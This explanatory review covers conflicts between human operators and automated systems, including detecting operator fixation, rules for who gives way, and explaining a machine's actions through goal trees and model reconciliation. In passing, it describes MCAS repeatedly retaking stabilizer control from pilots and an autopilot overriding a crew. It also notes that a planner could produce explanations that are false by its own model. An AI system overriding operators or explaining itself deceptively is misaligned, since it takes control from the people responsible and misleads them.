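| Let the robot return | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Share of time looking at the camera picture | 91% | 60% |
| Average number of display areas looked at | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Average rise in heart rate above resting level | 11.5 beats per minute | 1.6 beats per minute |

Within a second of the picture disappearing, nine of the 11 had looked at another part of the screen, five of them at the battery gauge.

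Tessier and Dehais give slightly different counts for the same experiment. They report that nine of 13 operators without the countermeasure fixated on the target, and nine of 11 with it gave up control at once. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance on either set of figures (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.009 for the 2011 counts and 0.02 for the 2012 counts).

It is less clear which part of the countermeasure worked. The countermeasure removed the picture, put an explanation where the operator was already looking, and stopped the robot in the meantime. No group saw the message over an uninterrupted picture, though that might have worked just as well.

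The countermeasure also appeared automatically when the battery failed, whether or not the operator had fixated on the target, so the experiment tested a remedy for tunnelling but not a way to detect it.

Tessier and Dehais describe rules that detect tunnelling from five measurements. Three come from the operator's eyes: the share of time spent looking at the camera picture, the number of display areas visited, and the number of moves between them. The other two are heart rate and its variation. The rules turn these measurements into scores for focus and cardiac stress, then combine the scores into a green, yellow or red alert.

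For one operator, who never understood the conflict, the alert turned red during manual steering and stayed red. For another, who perceived it, the alert also turned red then, but changed to yellow about five seconds after the conflict ended and to green about five seconds later.

Both alerts were therefore red before the battery failed. The rules detected the concentration that the task required. To recognise a conflict, the software would also need information that the robot was trying to leave. Two examples are too few to estimate how often the method would be wrong.

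Dehais and colleagues consider heart rate a poor guide during operation because it also responds to emotion, varies between people and is hard to interpret over short periods. They trust eye tracking more, and it also shows which display to remove.

But a conflict does not always narrow the operator's gaze. The pilots in Peysakhovich's eye-tracking study searched the displays instead, so a detector that checked only for a fixed stare would have missed the conflict.

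### Breaking a pilot's fixation

The idea of removing a display came from the earlier GHOST experiments, which Dehais and colleagues ran in a flight simulator in December 2002. The pilots' experience ranged from 5 to 3,500 hours. Most of them had to fly from Toulouse-Blagnac airport to Francazal, where bad weather either hid the runway until it was too late to land or covered it as they approached. The safe choice was to return to Blagnac.

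None of the seven pilots who received no help turned back. Four hit the ground, and the other three landed when the runway happened to appear between two banks of fog. All seven later admitted that their decision had been dangerous.

With another 12 pilots, an experimenter briefly blanked the instrument they were using to find Francazal. Two short messages appeared in its place, and the central display then showed an explanation of the problem and an instruction to fly back to Blagnac. Nine pilots did so. Of the other three, two crashed and one landed by chance. Two of these three said they had knowingly carried on to test the simulator. The third had circled Francazal five times before the first message and noticed none of the countermeasures.

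The wording of the message also mattered. Pilots ignored an early message, "Don't land", because they took it for a simulator fault. They responded at once to "Fly back to Blagnac", which told them what to do instead.

The two groups may not have been comparable, however. Five of the seven pilots without help crashed or landed after a single circuit of Francazal, whereas all 12 in the other group flew at least two circuits before the first countermeasure, so the groups already differed before anyone intervened. The experimenter also chose when to intervene, using the conflict program's output as a guide, so the experiments did not test a fully automatic system.

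Blanking an instrument at the wrong moment could itself cause an accident, so Dehais and colleagues recommend it only in highly hazardous situations, after ordinary alerts have failed. For the same reason, false alarms are a serious problem for any system that blanks instruments automatically.

### Recognising surprise from the body and face

Newer detectors look for signs that the operator is surprised. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) used data from 34 people without flight experience who performed several simulated cockpit tasks at once. After five minutes, either a very loud noise startled them or the display surprised them by switching to reverse video. Sensors recorded their heart activity, blood flow, breathing and skin conductance.

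| Distinction | Best accuracy | Errors | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise or normal | 89.6% | 10.4% | 50% |
| Surprise or startle | 85.7% | 14.3% | 50% |
| Surprise, startle or normal | 74.9% | 25.1% | 33.3% |

These figures are the best from several methods and time windows, and they are based on only 17 samples of each kind. When Sharma and colleagues compared two kinds, each test set contained about seven samples, so one mistake changed the accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

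Even a true error rate of 10% would be far too high for a cockpit. A detector that checked a pilot every seven seconds and misjudged 10.4% of normal periods would raise more than 50 false alarms an hour, while De Boer and Dekker estimated about three real surprises a year.

One way to tolerate false alarms is to ask the operator whether something is wrong. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) tested a robot arm that watches its user's face and listens for remarks. If the user seems to react while the arm is moving or within three seconds of a movement, the robot pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user reports no problem, the robot temporarily becomes less sensitive to facial expressions.

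Of the 28 participants, 14 used this robot and 14 used one that waited for them to report its errors. In an assembly task, the first robot detected errors after 9.0 seconds on average and the second after 11.2. In a packing task the averages were 4.8 and 6.7 seconds.

The first robot caught every error that its users noticed, but it depended heavily on their reports. Reactions accounted for only 38.5% of its detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task. Participants did not mind the unnecessary questions, and some took them as a sign that the robot was a good teammate, but a pilot might be less tolerant of them in the last minute of an approach.

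Reactions are also harder to interpret outside the laboratory. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People laughed in response to 35% of its errors, but in 33% of the interactions they also laughed when they were not reacting to an error. Phones, friends and passers-by all prompted reactions, especially when people were in groups. A detector that treated laughter as a sign of error would often be wrong.

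Other researchers are trying different sensors. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) use a camera worn on the neck to reconstruct the facial expressions of people watching a robot. Their detector beat standard methods based on video of the face, and worked particularly well on people whose reactions were already in its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses brain recordings from 12 people who watched a robot behave unexpectedly. A classifier for the brain's response to perceived errors provides simulated feedback for training a robot.

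All these detectors work only if a person has noticed something, so they would help little with the unnoticed climb in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator. Detecting that kind of conflict requires comparing what the machine is doing with what the operator has done or looked at.

### Measuring a conflict as a distance

The methods so far detect whether a conflict exists. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) measures how large it is, using one distance between the two parties' observations, another between their interpretations and a third between their actions.

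If *xA,i* is the machine's value for quantity *i* and *xH,i* is the human's, the observation distance is:

*d = √Σ(xA,i − xH,i)²*

For a single quantity this is just the difference between the two values. The action distance uses the same formula with control inputs in place of observations. For interpretation, each party assigns a probability to every possible reading of the situation, and the distance is the cross-entropy of the two sets of probabilities:

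*d = −Σ pA,i ln pH,i*

Take the earlier knowledge conflict, in which both agents want to reach 5,000 feet but disagree about the present altitude. The probabilities and climb rates here are invented:

| | Autopilot | Pilot | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed altitude, in thousands of feet | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability that the aircraft is too high or too low | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 1.47 |
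| Commanded climb, in thousands of feet per minute | −1 | +1 | 2 |

Separate distances for observations and actions help identify the kind of conflict. In a logical conflict, where both agents read 4,000 feet but one wants to climb and the other to descend, the observation distance is zero and the action distance is 2.

Wen then estimates the risk by multiplying the probability of a conflict by its severity, *e^d − 1*, where *d* is the distance. The probability rises from 0 when the distance is zero to 1 when it reaches a chosen maximum. If the maximum for altitude is 4, a symmetrical curve gives a probability of 0.5 at a distance of 2, which is halfway. The severity at that distance is *e² − 1*, or about 6.4, so the risk is about 3.2.

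This result depends on the units. If the analyst measures altitude in hundreds of feet, the distance is 20 and the severity is about 485 million, although nothing about the flight has changed. The analyst has to set the scale beforehand, for instance by deciding how large an altitude error is dangerous.

The interpretation distance is also flawed, because it isn't zero when the parties agree. If both assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.33. Subtracting the value the formula gives when the machine's probabilities are compared with themselves corrects this, and reduces the distance in the earlier example from 1.47 to 1.15.

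Filling in the pilot's column is a more basic problem. The software can read the pilot's actions from the controls, but it can only infer the altitude and probabilities the pilot has in mind. Wen acknowledges that quantifying human observation and interpretation is the main difficulty.

### Degrees of authority

Once the software has found a conflict, one of the parties usually has to give way. Tessier and Dehais define an agent's authority over a resource, such as a robot's steering, in relation to another agent that might use it. Authority has three degrees, from weakest to strongest:

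- **Access:** the agent can use the resource to reach a goal.
- **Pre-emption:** the agent can take the resource from the other agent whenever it needs to.
- **Guaranteed control:** once the agent has the resource, the other agent cannot take it away.

One agent's gain is the other's loss. If the operator has guaranteed control of the steering, for example, the robot can no longer pre-empt.

If both agents have only access, each must wait for the other to release the resource. If both can pre-empt, either can take control at any moment, and an agent that loses control keeps the right to take it back, so control can pass back and forth indefinitely.

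In supervised mode, the ISAE robot drove itself, but moving the joystick gave the operator control until they released it. An operator who still wanted to read the target could steer towards it, let go, see the robot turn towards base, and steer back. Control of the 737 MAX's stabilizer alternated between the crews and MCAS in the same way.

### Rules for who gives way

A designer can end such a loop by giving one agent guaranteed control, at least for a time. The simplest choice is to let the operator always prevail, so that a person can step in when the machine is wrong. This rule fails when the operator is wrong. The GHOST pilots had full control of their aircraft, and four of the seven who received no help flew into the ground.

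The rule can also cause a later conflict if the machine doesn't detect that it no longer has control, as happened when Ressac's safety pilot took over in the rain.

Another rule lets the machine override the operator when the operator is about to exceed a safety limit. The machine can act faster than a person, which matters close to a speed limit. Dehais and colleagues describe a case where this rule fails during a landing approach. The crew have already selected the altitude to climb to if they abandon the landing. While the flaps are extending, the aircraft exceeds the speed allowed for that setting. The autopilot stops the descent and climbs towards the selected altitude, although the crew still want to land. A faulty sensor may also cause the machine to enforce a limit that the aircraft is nowhere near.

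More flexible rules give control to whichever agent is better placed at the time. The designer might consider how many seconds remain, who has the better information, and who is free to act. *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* describes each party in similar terms, by its competence, its availability and what it is supposed to do. Other designs use statistics on which agent usually does a task better, but Tessier and Dehais point out that an average combines very different situations.

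A flexible rule fails when the parties disagree about the quantity it depends on. The operators who kept control of the ISAE robot thought there was time to finish, so a rule based on available time would have needed reliable estimates of the remaining power and of how long the task would take. A rule based on the quality of information has a similar weakness, because sensor errors can go undetected.

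Wen suggests referring the dispute to someone outside the human-machine team. This might work in a chemical plant where a reaction takes an hour to become dangerous. It would not have helped with MCAS, which could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

### Settling a dispute by shared rules

People often settle who goes first by appealing to a rule they both accept, such as a highway code. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) gives software agents a way to do the same. The designer turns each rule into an argument, specifies which arguments defeat which, and adds a test for whether an agent may use an argument in the current situation.

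Suppose two agents want to cross the same square. The higher rank has right of way, except that an agent on a task goes before an agent without one, regardless of rank. The first agent has rank 2 and a task. The second has rank 4 and no task. Their dispute takes three steps:

1. The first agent claims right of way.
2. The second replies that it has the higher rank. This is true and defeats the claim.
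3. The first replies that it has a task and the second does not. This is also true, and it defeats the argument from rank.

The second agent has no valid reply, so it gives way. The program can also use the exchange to explain the outcome, by showing the winning argument and one that it defeated.

Raymond and colleagues tested such explanations with 35 people who played a game against eight software agents. The players had to cross a grid quickly without collisions, and four of the agents had right of way over them. Each player had two, four or nine rules, and played once with explanations and once without.

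Players with nine rules scored higher with explanations than without (p = 0.019). Players with two rules scored lower with explanations (p = 0.03), perhaps because reading them took longer than applying the rules. But each explanation included the winning argument, which revealed who should give way, so the higher scores do not show that players understood the nine rules any better.

The method suits disputes over priority, in which both parties accept the facts. It is less useful in a knowledge conflict, because each agent checks its arguments against its own information. An autopilot whose altimeter reads too high could apply the rule that an aircraft above its assigned altitude must descend, and win the argument even though the aircraft was too low. To prevent this, the designer would need rules about evidence as well as priority, such as one that defeats any argument based on a sensor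 whose reading conflicts with another's.

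## Explaining an action by the machine's goals and beliefs

To resolve a knowledge conflict, an operator needs to know which of the machine's beliefs led to its action. This is easiest to find out with software that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as separate items that another program can read. Such software is called a BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent. A belief is a stored statement about the world, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to.

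Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues argue in *Why Bad Coffee?* that an autonomous system should explain its actions the way people explain their own, in terms of what they wanted, believed and preferred.

### How a BDI agent chooses an action

Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, reduce the approach to a very small programming language and illustrate it with a Mars rover. The rover has four plans:

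| If the rover believes that | It will |
|---|---|
| It has received a message to take a sample | Adopt the goal of reaching the sampling location |
| It is at the start, the terrain is safe, and it has that goal | Drive to a waypoint |
| It is at the waypoint, the terrain is safe, and it has that goal | Drive to the location and adopt the goal of taking a sample |
| It is at the location and has the goal of taking a sample | Drill |

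The rover repeats three stages. It first updates its beliefs from its sensors and messages. It then finds the plans whose conditions all hold and selects the one with the highest priority, breaking ties at random. Finally, it carries out that plan, which may change its beliefs as well as move it. If no plan's conditions all hold, the rover does nothing.

Suppose the terrain becomes unsafe when the rover reaches the waypoint. The third plan no longer applies and neither does any other, so the rover stays where it is. An operator who believes the terrain is still safe will see the rover stop halfway for no apparent reason.

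### Answering "why did you do that?"

In larger agents, a step in a plan can itself be a goal with several plans of its own. The result is a goal tree, with the overall goal at the top and actions at the ends of the branches. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the tree of an agent that wants coffee and can get it in one of three ways:

- **Kitchen coffee** is free but poor, and is possible if a staff card is available. The agent gets a card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. The card can be its own or a colleague's.
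- **Office coffee** is free and decent, and is possible if a colleague called Ann is in her office. The agent goes there, takes a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
- **Shop coffee** is good but expensive, and is possible if the agent has money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

One day the agent has its own card and some money, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. To explain why it got its own card, a program starts at that action and works up the tree:

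1. **Find the goal the action served.** The agent wanted kitchen coffee. The program leaves out the more general goal of getting coffee because it is less informative.
2. **Find the beliefs that made the action possible.** The agent had its own card, and a staff card was available.
3. **Find the conditions that ruled out alternatives.** Ann was not in her office.
4. **Find the preferences that decided between the remaining options.** The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

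The full answer therefore has six items. The program also checks what each action requires, but omits any requirement that an earlier step guaranteed. For example, if the agent had bought coffee at the shop, the answer would leave out that the agent was at the shop, because it had just gone there.

### Asking "why this rather than that?"

An operator who asks why the machine did something often has an alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Winikoff's program uses the foil to shorten its explanations. It removes goals and conditions above both actions in the tree, since they apply equally to both. It also removes the requirements of earlier actions, on the assumption that the operator is asking about the first unexpected action.

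If the operator asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of the six items remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Both cards would have led to kitchen coffee, so Ann and the shop are irrelevant.

The saving depends on where the two actions part in the tree. Suppose the operator asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to Ann's office. These actions belong to different ways of getting coffee, and Winikoff's rules then keep all six items:

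| Item in the answer | Why your own card? | Rather than a colleague's? | Rather than going to Ann's office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Had its own card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Yes | No | Yes |
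| **Number of items** | **6** | **2** | **6** |

A person would probably answer the last question by saying that Ann was out. The filter removes what the two actions share, but it does not single out the one fact that decides between them. If the operator doesn't name a foil, the program combines the answers for every possible foil, which here also gives all six items.

Contrastive answers usually shorten explanations more in bigger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten items, so the reduction increased with the length of the full answer.

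Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, get closer to the deciding fact by using a log of what the agent did. In their example, a household robot orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. The program finds the plan that produced the order and the plan that would have fetched the beer, then lists the conditions that only the second plan required. The only such condition is that there is beer in the fridge. The program then searches backwards through the log for the moment when the robot stopped believing this. According to Davies and Esfandiari, Winikoff's method would reduce four items to the same condition but would not identify the event that changed the robot's belief.

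Knowing the event helps pilots understand how they got into a mode, but the most recent event may not be enough. In another of Davies and Esfandiari's examples, a car turns left instead of right. The right turn was ruled out when the car dropped its choice of that route, but knowing this tells the passenger almost nothing. The useful reason, a report of heavy traffic, is earlier in the log.

### What the 2026 study found

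Winikoff ran an online survey of adults fluent in English to find out whether people benefit from shorter answers. Of 161 responses, 104 remained after exclusions. Each participant read about a search-and-rescue drone and a pancake-making robot, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether they believed it had done the right thing. Those who received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their own understanding. After the third scenario with each system, participants answered a longer set of questions about their trust in it.

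| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Higher for both systems | No significant difference for either kind |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Higher in 2 of 6 scenarios | Lower with full explanations in 2 of 6 scenarios; no significant difference with contrastive ones |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in 1 of 6 scenarios | Not measured |
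| Quality of the explanation | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Level of detail | No significant difference | Not measured |

The trust result is the most consistent. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 for the drone (p = 0.04). The medians with full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. The medians with no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5.

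The result for understanding is weak. Winikoff tested it separately in six scenarios, and the only significant result had p = 0.04. If the explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. After a standard correction for six tests, this effect and one of the two effects on confidence are no longer significant. Participants also rated their own understanding of the system, which may differ from how well they could predict it.

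At the end, all participants saw both explanations for each scenario and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.

They may have preferred the full explanation in two scenarios because of the foil the program chose. In one, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The program had used tossing the pancake as the foil, so it left out that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station. The foil was charging the battery, so the contrastive explanation mentioned only that the drone was not yet at the station. This would not have helped a reader who wondered why the drone was not helping the rescuer it had agreed to guide. Winikoff recommends letting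 users name the foil themselves.

Length may not be the only reason the full explanations did badly. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation gave its task as guiding the rescuer. The contrastive explanations left out that statement. Participants may have trusted the drone less because its full explanation looked wrong.

Winikoff excluded 27 people, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, because their short and long trust ratings disagreed. The exclusions are another concern because they were based on answers about one of the study's main outcomes.

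The evidence therefore supports choosing a contrastive explanation over a long, full one, provided that the foil matches what the operator expected. It doesn't show that either kind is better than no explanation. Participants were judging systems that had acted sensibly, and they had no controls to operate, so their answers are weak evidence of what an operator would do during a conflict.

### Finding the disagreement by asking questions

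An operator may not know enough to name the right foil or to ask about the right belief. Dennis and Oren propose a dialogue in which the operator and the agent compare their accounts of what happened until they find a difference. In the rover example, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The operator asks why the rover did not drive on from the waypoint.
2. The rover asks why the operator expected it to.
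3. The operator names the plan that should have applied, and lists its conditions.
4. The rover agrees that it was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the location, but disagrees that the terrain was safe.
5. The operator asks why, and the rover replies that it perceived a change in the terrain shortly before.

The disagreement can also be about the plans. In a second example, a robot inspects some storage barrels when the operator expected it to inspect a wall. The operator knows that both inspections are due but believes that the wall has priority, whereas the robot's program gives the two equal priority. Correcting the operator's beliefs about the wall or the barrels would therefore not have helped.

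Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about which action took place, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a difference in what they perceived, which plans they know or how they rank those plans. However, both sides in their tests were software. Dennis and Oren also assume that each side reasons correctly from its own information, so the method would not detect that an operator knew the rule but forgot to apply it, as the pilots Pizziol and colleagues studied may have done.

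Many of the program's dialogues also contained needless digressions. Dennis and Oren's remedy is for each side to ask only about points of disagreement. Researchers studying planning robots go further and calculate the smallest correction to the operator's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in that model, even if it still differs from the robot's model in other ways.

### Conflicts that have happened and conflicts that are expected

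The explanations so far cover only the machine's side. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) also covers the other party, using a formal model of conflict that gives each agent a set of actions, a ranked list of goals and a set of beliefs that may be false. An agent is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no available strategy is clearly the best for meeting its goals. For example, two cars may approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, each with the goal of getting through without a collision.

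Their explanations differ depending on whether the conflict has already occurred:

| | Observed conflict | Anticipated conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine's side** | What it tried to do, for what goal, and in what situation | What it intends to do, for what goal, and in what situation |
| **The other side** | What the other party did, and how this prevented the machine from reaching its goal | How the machine believes the other party sees the situation, what it wants, and what it will do |

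On the narrow road, a car could explain an observed conflict by saying that it tried to drive through to continue its journey but the other car entered first. Before either car entered, it could say that it intended to go through but believed the other driver also expected to go first.

The second form would be more useful in the earlier knowledge conflict about altitude. The autopilot could report that it was about to descend to 5,000 feet because it measured an altitude of 6,000, but that the pilot appeared to believe the aircraft was at 4,000 and would probably climb. The pilot could then check the altimeters before the two acted against each other. However, the autopilot would have to estimate the pilot's beliefs to give this warning, whereas an explanation of an observed conflict can rely on what the pilot did.

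Rakow and colleagues also distinguish an actual conflict from one that an agent only believes to exist. If an agent believes there is a conflict but the road is wide enough for both cars, better information ends the conflict. The opposite error, missing an actual conflict, is harder to explain. A car that cannot detect a cyclist's discomfort may overtake too closely without registering any conflict, so it has none to report. The proposal is conceptual, and Rakow and colleagues did not test these explanations with drivers.

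### When such an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation reports what produced the action. An explanation from a goal tree is faithful only if the machine used those goals and beliefs to choose its action. If engineers draw the tree afterwards for a machine that works in some other way, the explanations may be plausible but wrong. This is a particular problem for learned systems, which may have no explicit goals to read.

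Even a real BDI agent can depart from its tree. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, therefore compute explanations from a record of each run that gives a time for every belief, plan and action. In one example, a cleaning robot repeats the same plan to check a series of places for rubbish. The explanation for picking up an item includes both the belief that there was no rubbish and the belief that there was some. These would contradict each other without the times, which show that the robot found no rubbish at the first step and some at the second.

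Explanations can also get preferences wrong. The rules for the coffee agent treat any option that was available but not chosen as less preferred. But the rover chooses at random between plans of equal priority, and Jason, a widely used BDI programming language, takes the first applicable plan in the programmer's list. Reporting a preference would be false for the rover's random choice, and for Jason's choice it might reflect only the order of the code. *AgentSpeaX* reports a preference in Jason only if the record contains separate evidence of one.

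A faithful explanation can still contain a false belief. If MCAS had explained its action this way, it would have reported that it was lowering the nose because the angle of attack was too high. That report would have given the real reason for the action, even though the sensor was wrong. It might have helped the crew by directing their attention to the sensor. But the questions in Dennis and Oren's dialogue end once the system answers "I perceived it", so the crew would have needed another way to check the reading.

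The operator may also ask about something outside the tree. If an operator asks why a drone didn't request permission, and the designers never gave it a plan for doing so, Winikoff's program has no valid foil to compare. Dennis and Oren's dialogue handles this somewhat better, because the machine can reply that it has no such plan. Neither method can explain why the designers left the plan out.

Finally, the operator has to understand the items in the answer. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports a proposal that something should count as an explanation only for a group of people who would understand the matter after receiving it. In the proposal's example, a navigation system takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction to avoid an accident. The log of traffic messages would explain the detour to an engineer,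 but most drivers would need a symbol on the map or a short message.

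## Working out the smallest correction to the operator's expectations

A full explanation of a machine's reasons will often repeat things the operator already knows. Model reconciliation avoids this by starting from what the operator expects. A program compares the machine's model with the operator's beliefs about the machine and works out which beliefs have to change for the machine's plan to make sense. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, for robots that plan their own sequences of actions. They compared earlier planning systems, which explained a plan only in terms of the system's own model, to an actor delivering a soliloquy. Such an explanation may suit an engineer who knows the system thoroughly, but it can miss what an ordinary operator has misunderstood.

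### Two models and one plan

A planning robot's model describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it), effects (what it changes) and a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions, and the planner looks for the one that reaches the goal with the lowest total cost.

The machine plans with its own model, *M*R. The operator's model of the machine, *M*H, contains what the operator believes about the same situation, goal and actions. Rushby wrote these beliefs as a state machine, whereas Chakraborti and colleagues write them in the same planning language as *M*R, so a program can compare the two models line by line.

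The cost of a plan π in a model *M*, written *C(π, M)*, is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in that model. If the plan fails, its cost is infinite. *C\*(M)* is the cost of the cheapest plan in the model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in its own model, but it puzzles the operator when:

*C(π, M*H*) > C\*(M*H*)*

This means that the operator either sees a cheaper plan or thinks that the robot's plan won't work.

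An explanation, *E*, is a set of corrections to the operator's model. Each correction adds one missing statement or removes one false one, and it must bring the operator's model closer to the machine's. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model:

*C(π, M*H* + E) = C\*(M*H* + E)*

The operator can then find no better plan, though they may still be wrong about other things. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could also generate explanations that are false according to its own model if corrections no longer had to agree with that model.

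### The Fetch robot

The main example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Before driving, Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso into a crouch, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch, so that the arm can rest on the base. None of this is obvious to a first-time operator.

Suppose Fetch has to carry a block from one place to another, and every action costs 1. Its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. The operator expects the same plan without the tuck, which would cost 3. Three statements are missing from the operator's model:

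- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires crouching.
- Tucking also crouches.

The robot could tell the operator any combination of these, which gives eight possible models:

| What the robot tells the operator | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan | Robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | 4 | **Yes** |
| Moving requires crouching | Plan fails | 4 | No |
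| Tucking also crouches | 4 | 3 | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; moving requires crouching | Plan fails | 5 | No |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking also crouches | 4 | 4 | **Yes** |
| Moving requires crouching; tucking also crouches | 4 | 4 | **Yes** |
| All three | 4 | 4 | **Yes** |

The full explanation gives all three corrections. The minimal explanation is the shortest complete one, which here is that the robot must have its arm tucked to move. Once the operator knows this, the three-step plan no longer works in their model, and they can find no better plan than the robot's.

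But the minimal explanation may stop working when the operator learns another true fact about the robot. Suppose they later read in the manual that Fetch has to crouch before it moves. They still don't know that tucking makes it crouch, so they now expect five steps, with a separate crouch after the tuck, and the robot's correct plan seems to leave out a necessary step.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. If the robot says that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm also makes it crouch, the operator can later learn that moving requires crouching too, and the plan will still make sense. The paper gives the other pair of corrections that works: moving requires crouching, and tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

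The two pairs are equally long, but the published pair is less safe if the operator might take over. After hearing it, an operator could reasonably conclude that crouching is enough and drive off with the arm stretched out. If the operator instead hears that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking also makes the robot crouch, every plan that looks valid to them also works on the real robot. The definition of a complete explanation doesn't distinguish between the two pairs because it covers only the plan that the robot is explaining.

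The order of the corrections can matter too. In the published pair, if the robot first says that moving requires crouching, its plan looks impossible until the operator hears the rest. In the reverse order, the plan looks at worst one step too long. Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) argue in *Order Matters* that people revise their expectations after each piece of an explanation instead of waiting for the end. They learned people's preferred orders from explanations participants gave in a scavenger-hunt task, then tested the idea in an escape-room task. Explanations in a suitable order led to better performance and less mental effort than two simpler methods.

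### Searching through the corrections

To find a minimal explanation, the program starts from the operator's model and tries each correction on its own, then every pair, and so on. It stops at the first set that makes the robot's plan optimal. To save time, it first tries corrections to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the operator would currently prefer.

For a lasting explanation, the program starts from the machine's model and looks for the largest set of statements that it can safely leave out. With Fetch, leaving out "tucking also crouches" makes the robot's plan fail, so every lasting explanation must include it. The robot can omit either of the other two statements but not both, so two pairs work. Once the program finds that leaving out a set of statements makes the plan fail, it can skip every larger set that contains that set.

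How many corrections an explanation can leave out depends on the task. In four problems about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues created ten differences between the models. The minimal explanations needed two or three corrections, and the lasting ones needed three to five. In four delivery problems with five differences, the minimal explanations needed four or five corrections, so they could leave out at most one.

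The search is slow because the program has to solve a new planning problem for each set of corrections it tests, and each additional difference doubles the number of possible sets. These are the times for minimal explanations in the block-stacking problems, on a 12-core computer:

| Differences between the models | Fastest of four problems | Slowest of four problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
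| 5 | 6.0 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 7 | 7.3 seconds | 607 seconds |
| 10 | 48 seconds | 6,850 seconds |

Nearly two hours is too long for an operator watching a robot do something strange. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, such as whether the robot's plan now works and whether each action in it contributes something. But this version can stop too early. In two of the delivery problems, it produced three corrections when the shortest complete explanation had five.

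The operator can make the correction easier to work out by naming the plan they expected. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a version in which the robot's plan has to be at least as good as the operator's alternatives, rather than the best possible plan. This can shorten the explanation, though the operator may then think of another alternative and ask again.

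The method also depends on being able to find optimal plans. In hybrid systems, which combine discrete modes with continuously changing quantities such as altitude, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists. When a planner fails to find one, the operator can't tell whether the task is impossible or just too hard for the planner. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) adapts model reconciliation to cases where no plan exists, correcting the operator's model to show why the goal can't be reached.

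### Acting as expected instead

A robot can sometimes avoid explaining itself by doing what the operator expects. An explicable plan works in the robot's model and is close to optimal in the operator's, even if the robot has a better plan. Fetch doesn't have this option, because the expected three-step plan might tip it over.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose a plan and an explanation together. The plan must work in the machine's model and be optimal in the operator's corrected model. Among the combinations that qualify, the planner picks the one with the lowest value of:

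*number of corrections + α × (C(π, M*R*) − C\*(M*R*))*

The part in brackets is the extra cost of departing from the robot's best plan, and the designer sets the weight α. The larger α is, the more the robot favors following its best plan and explaining it over choosing a costlier plan that needs less explanation.

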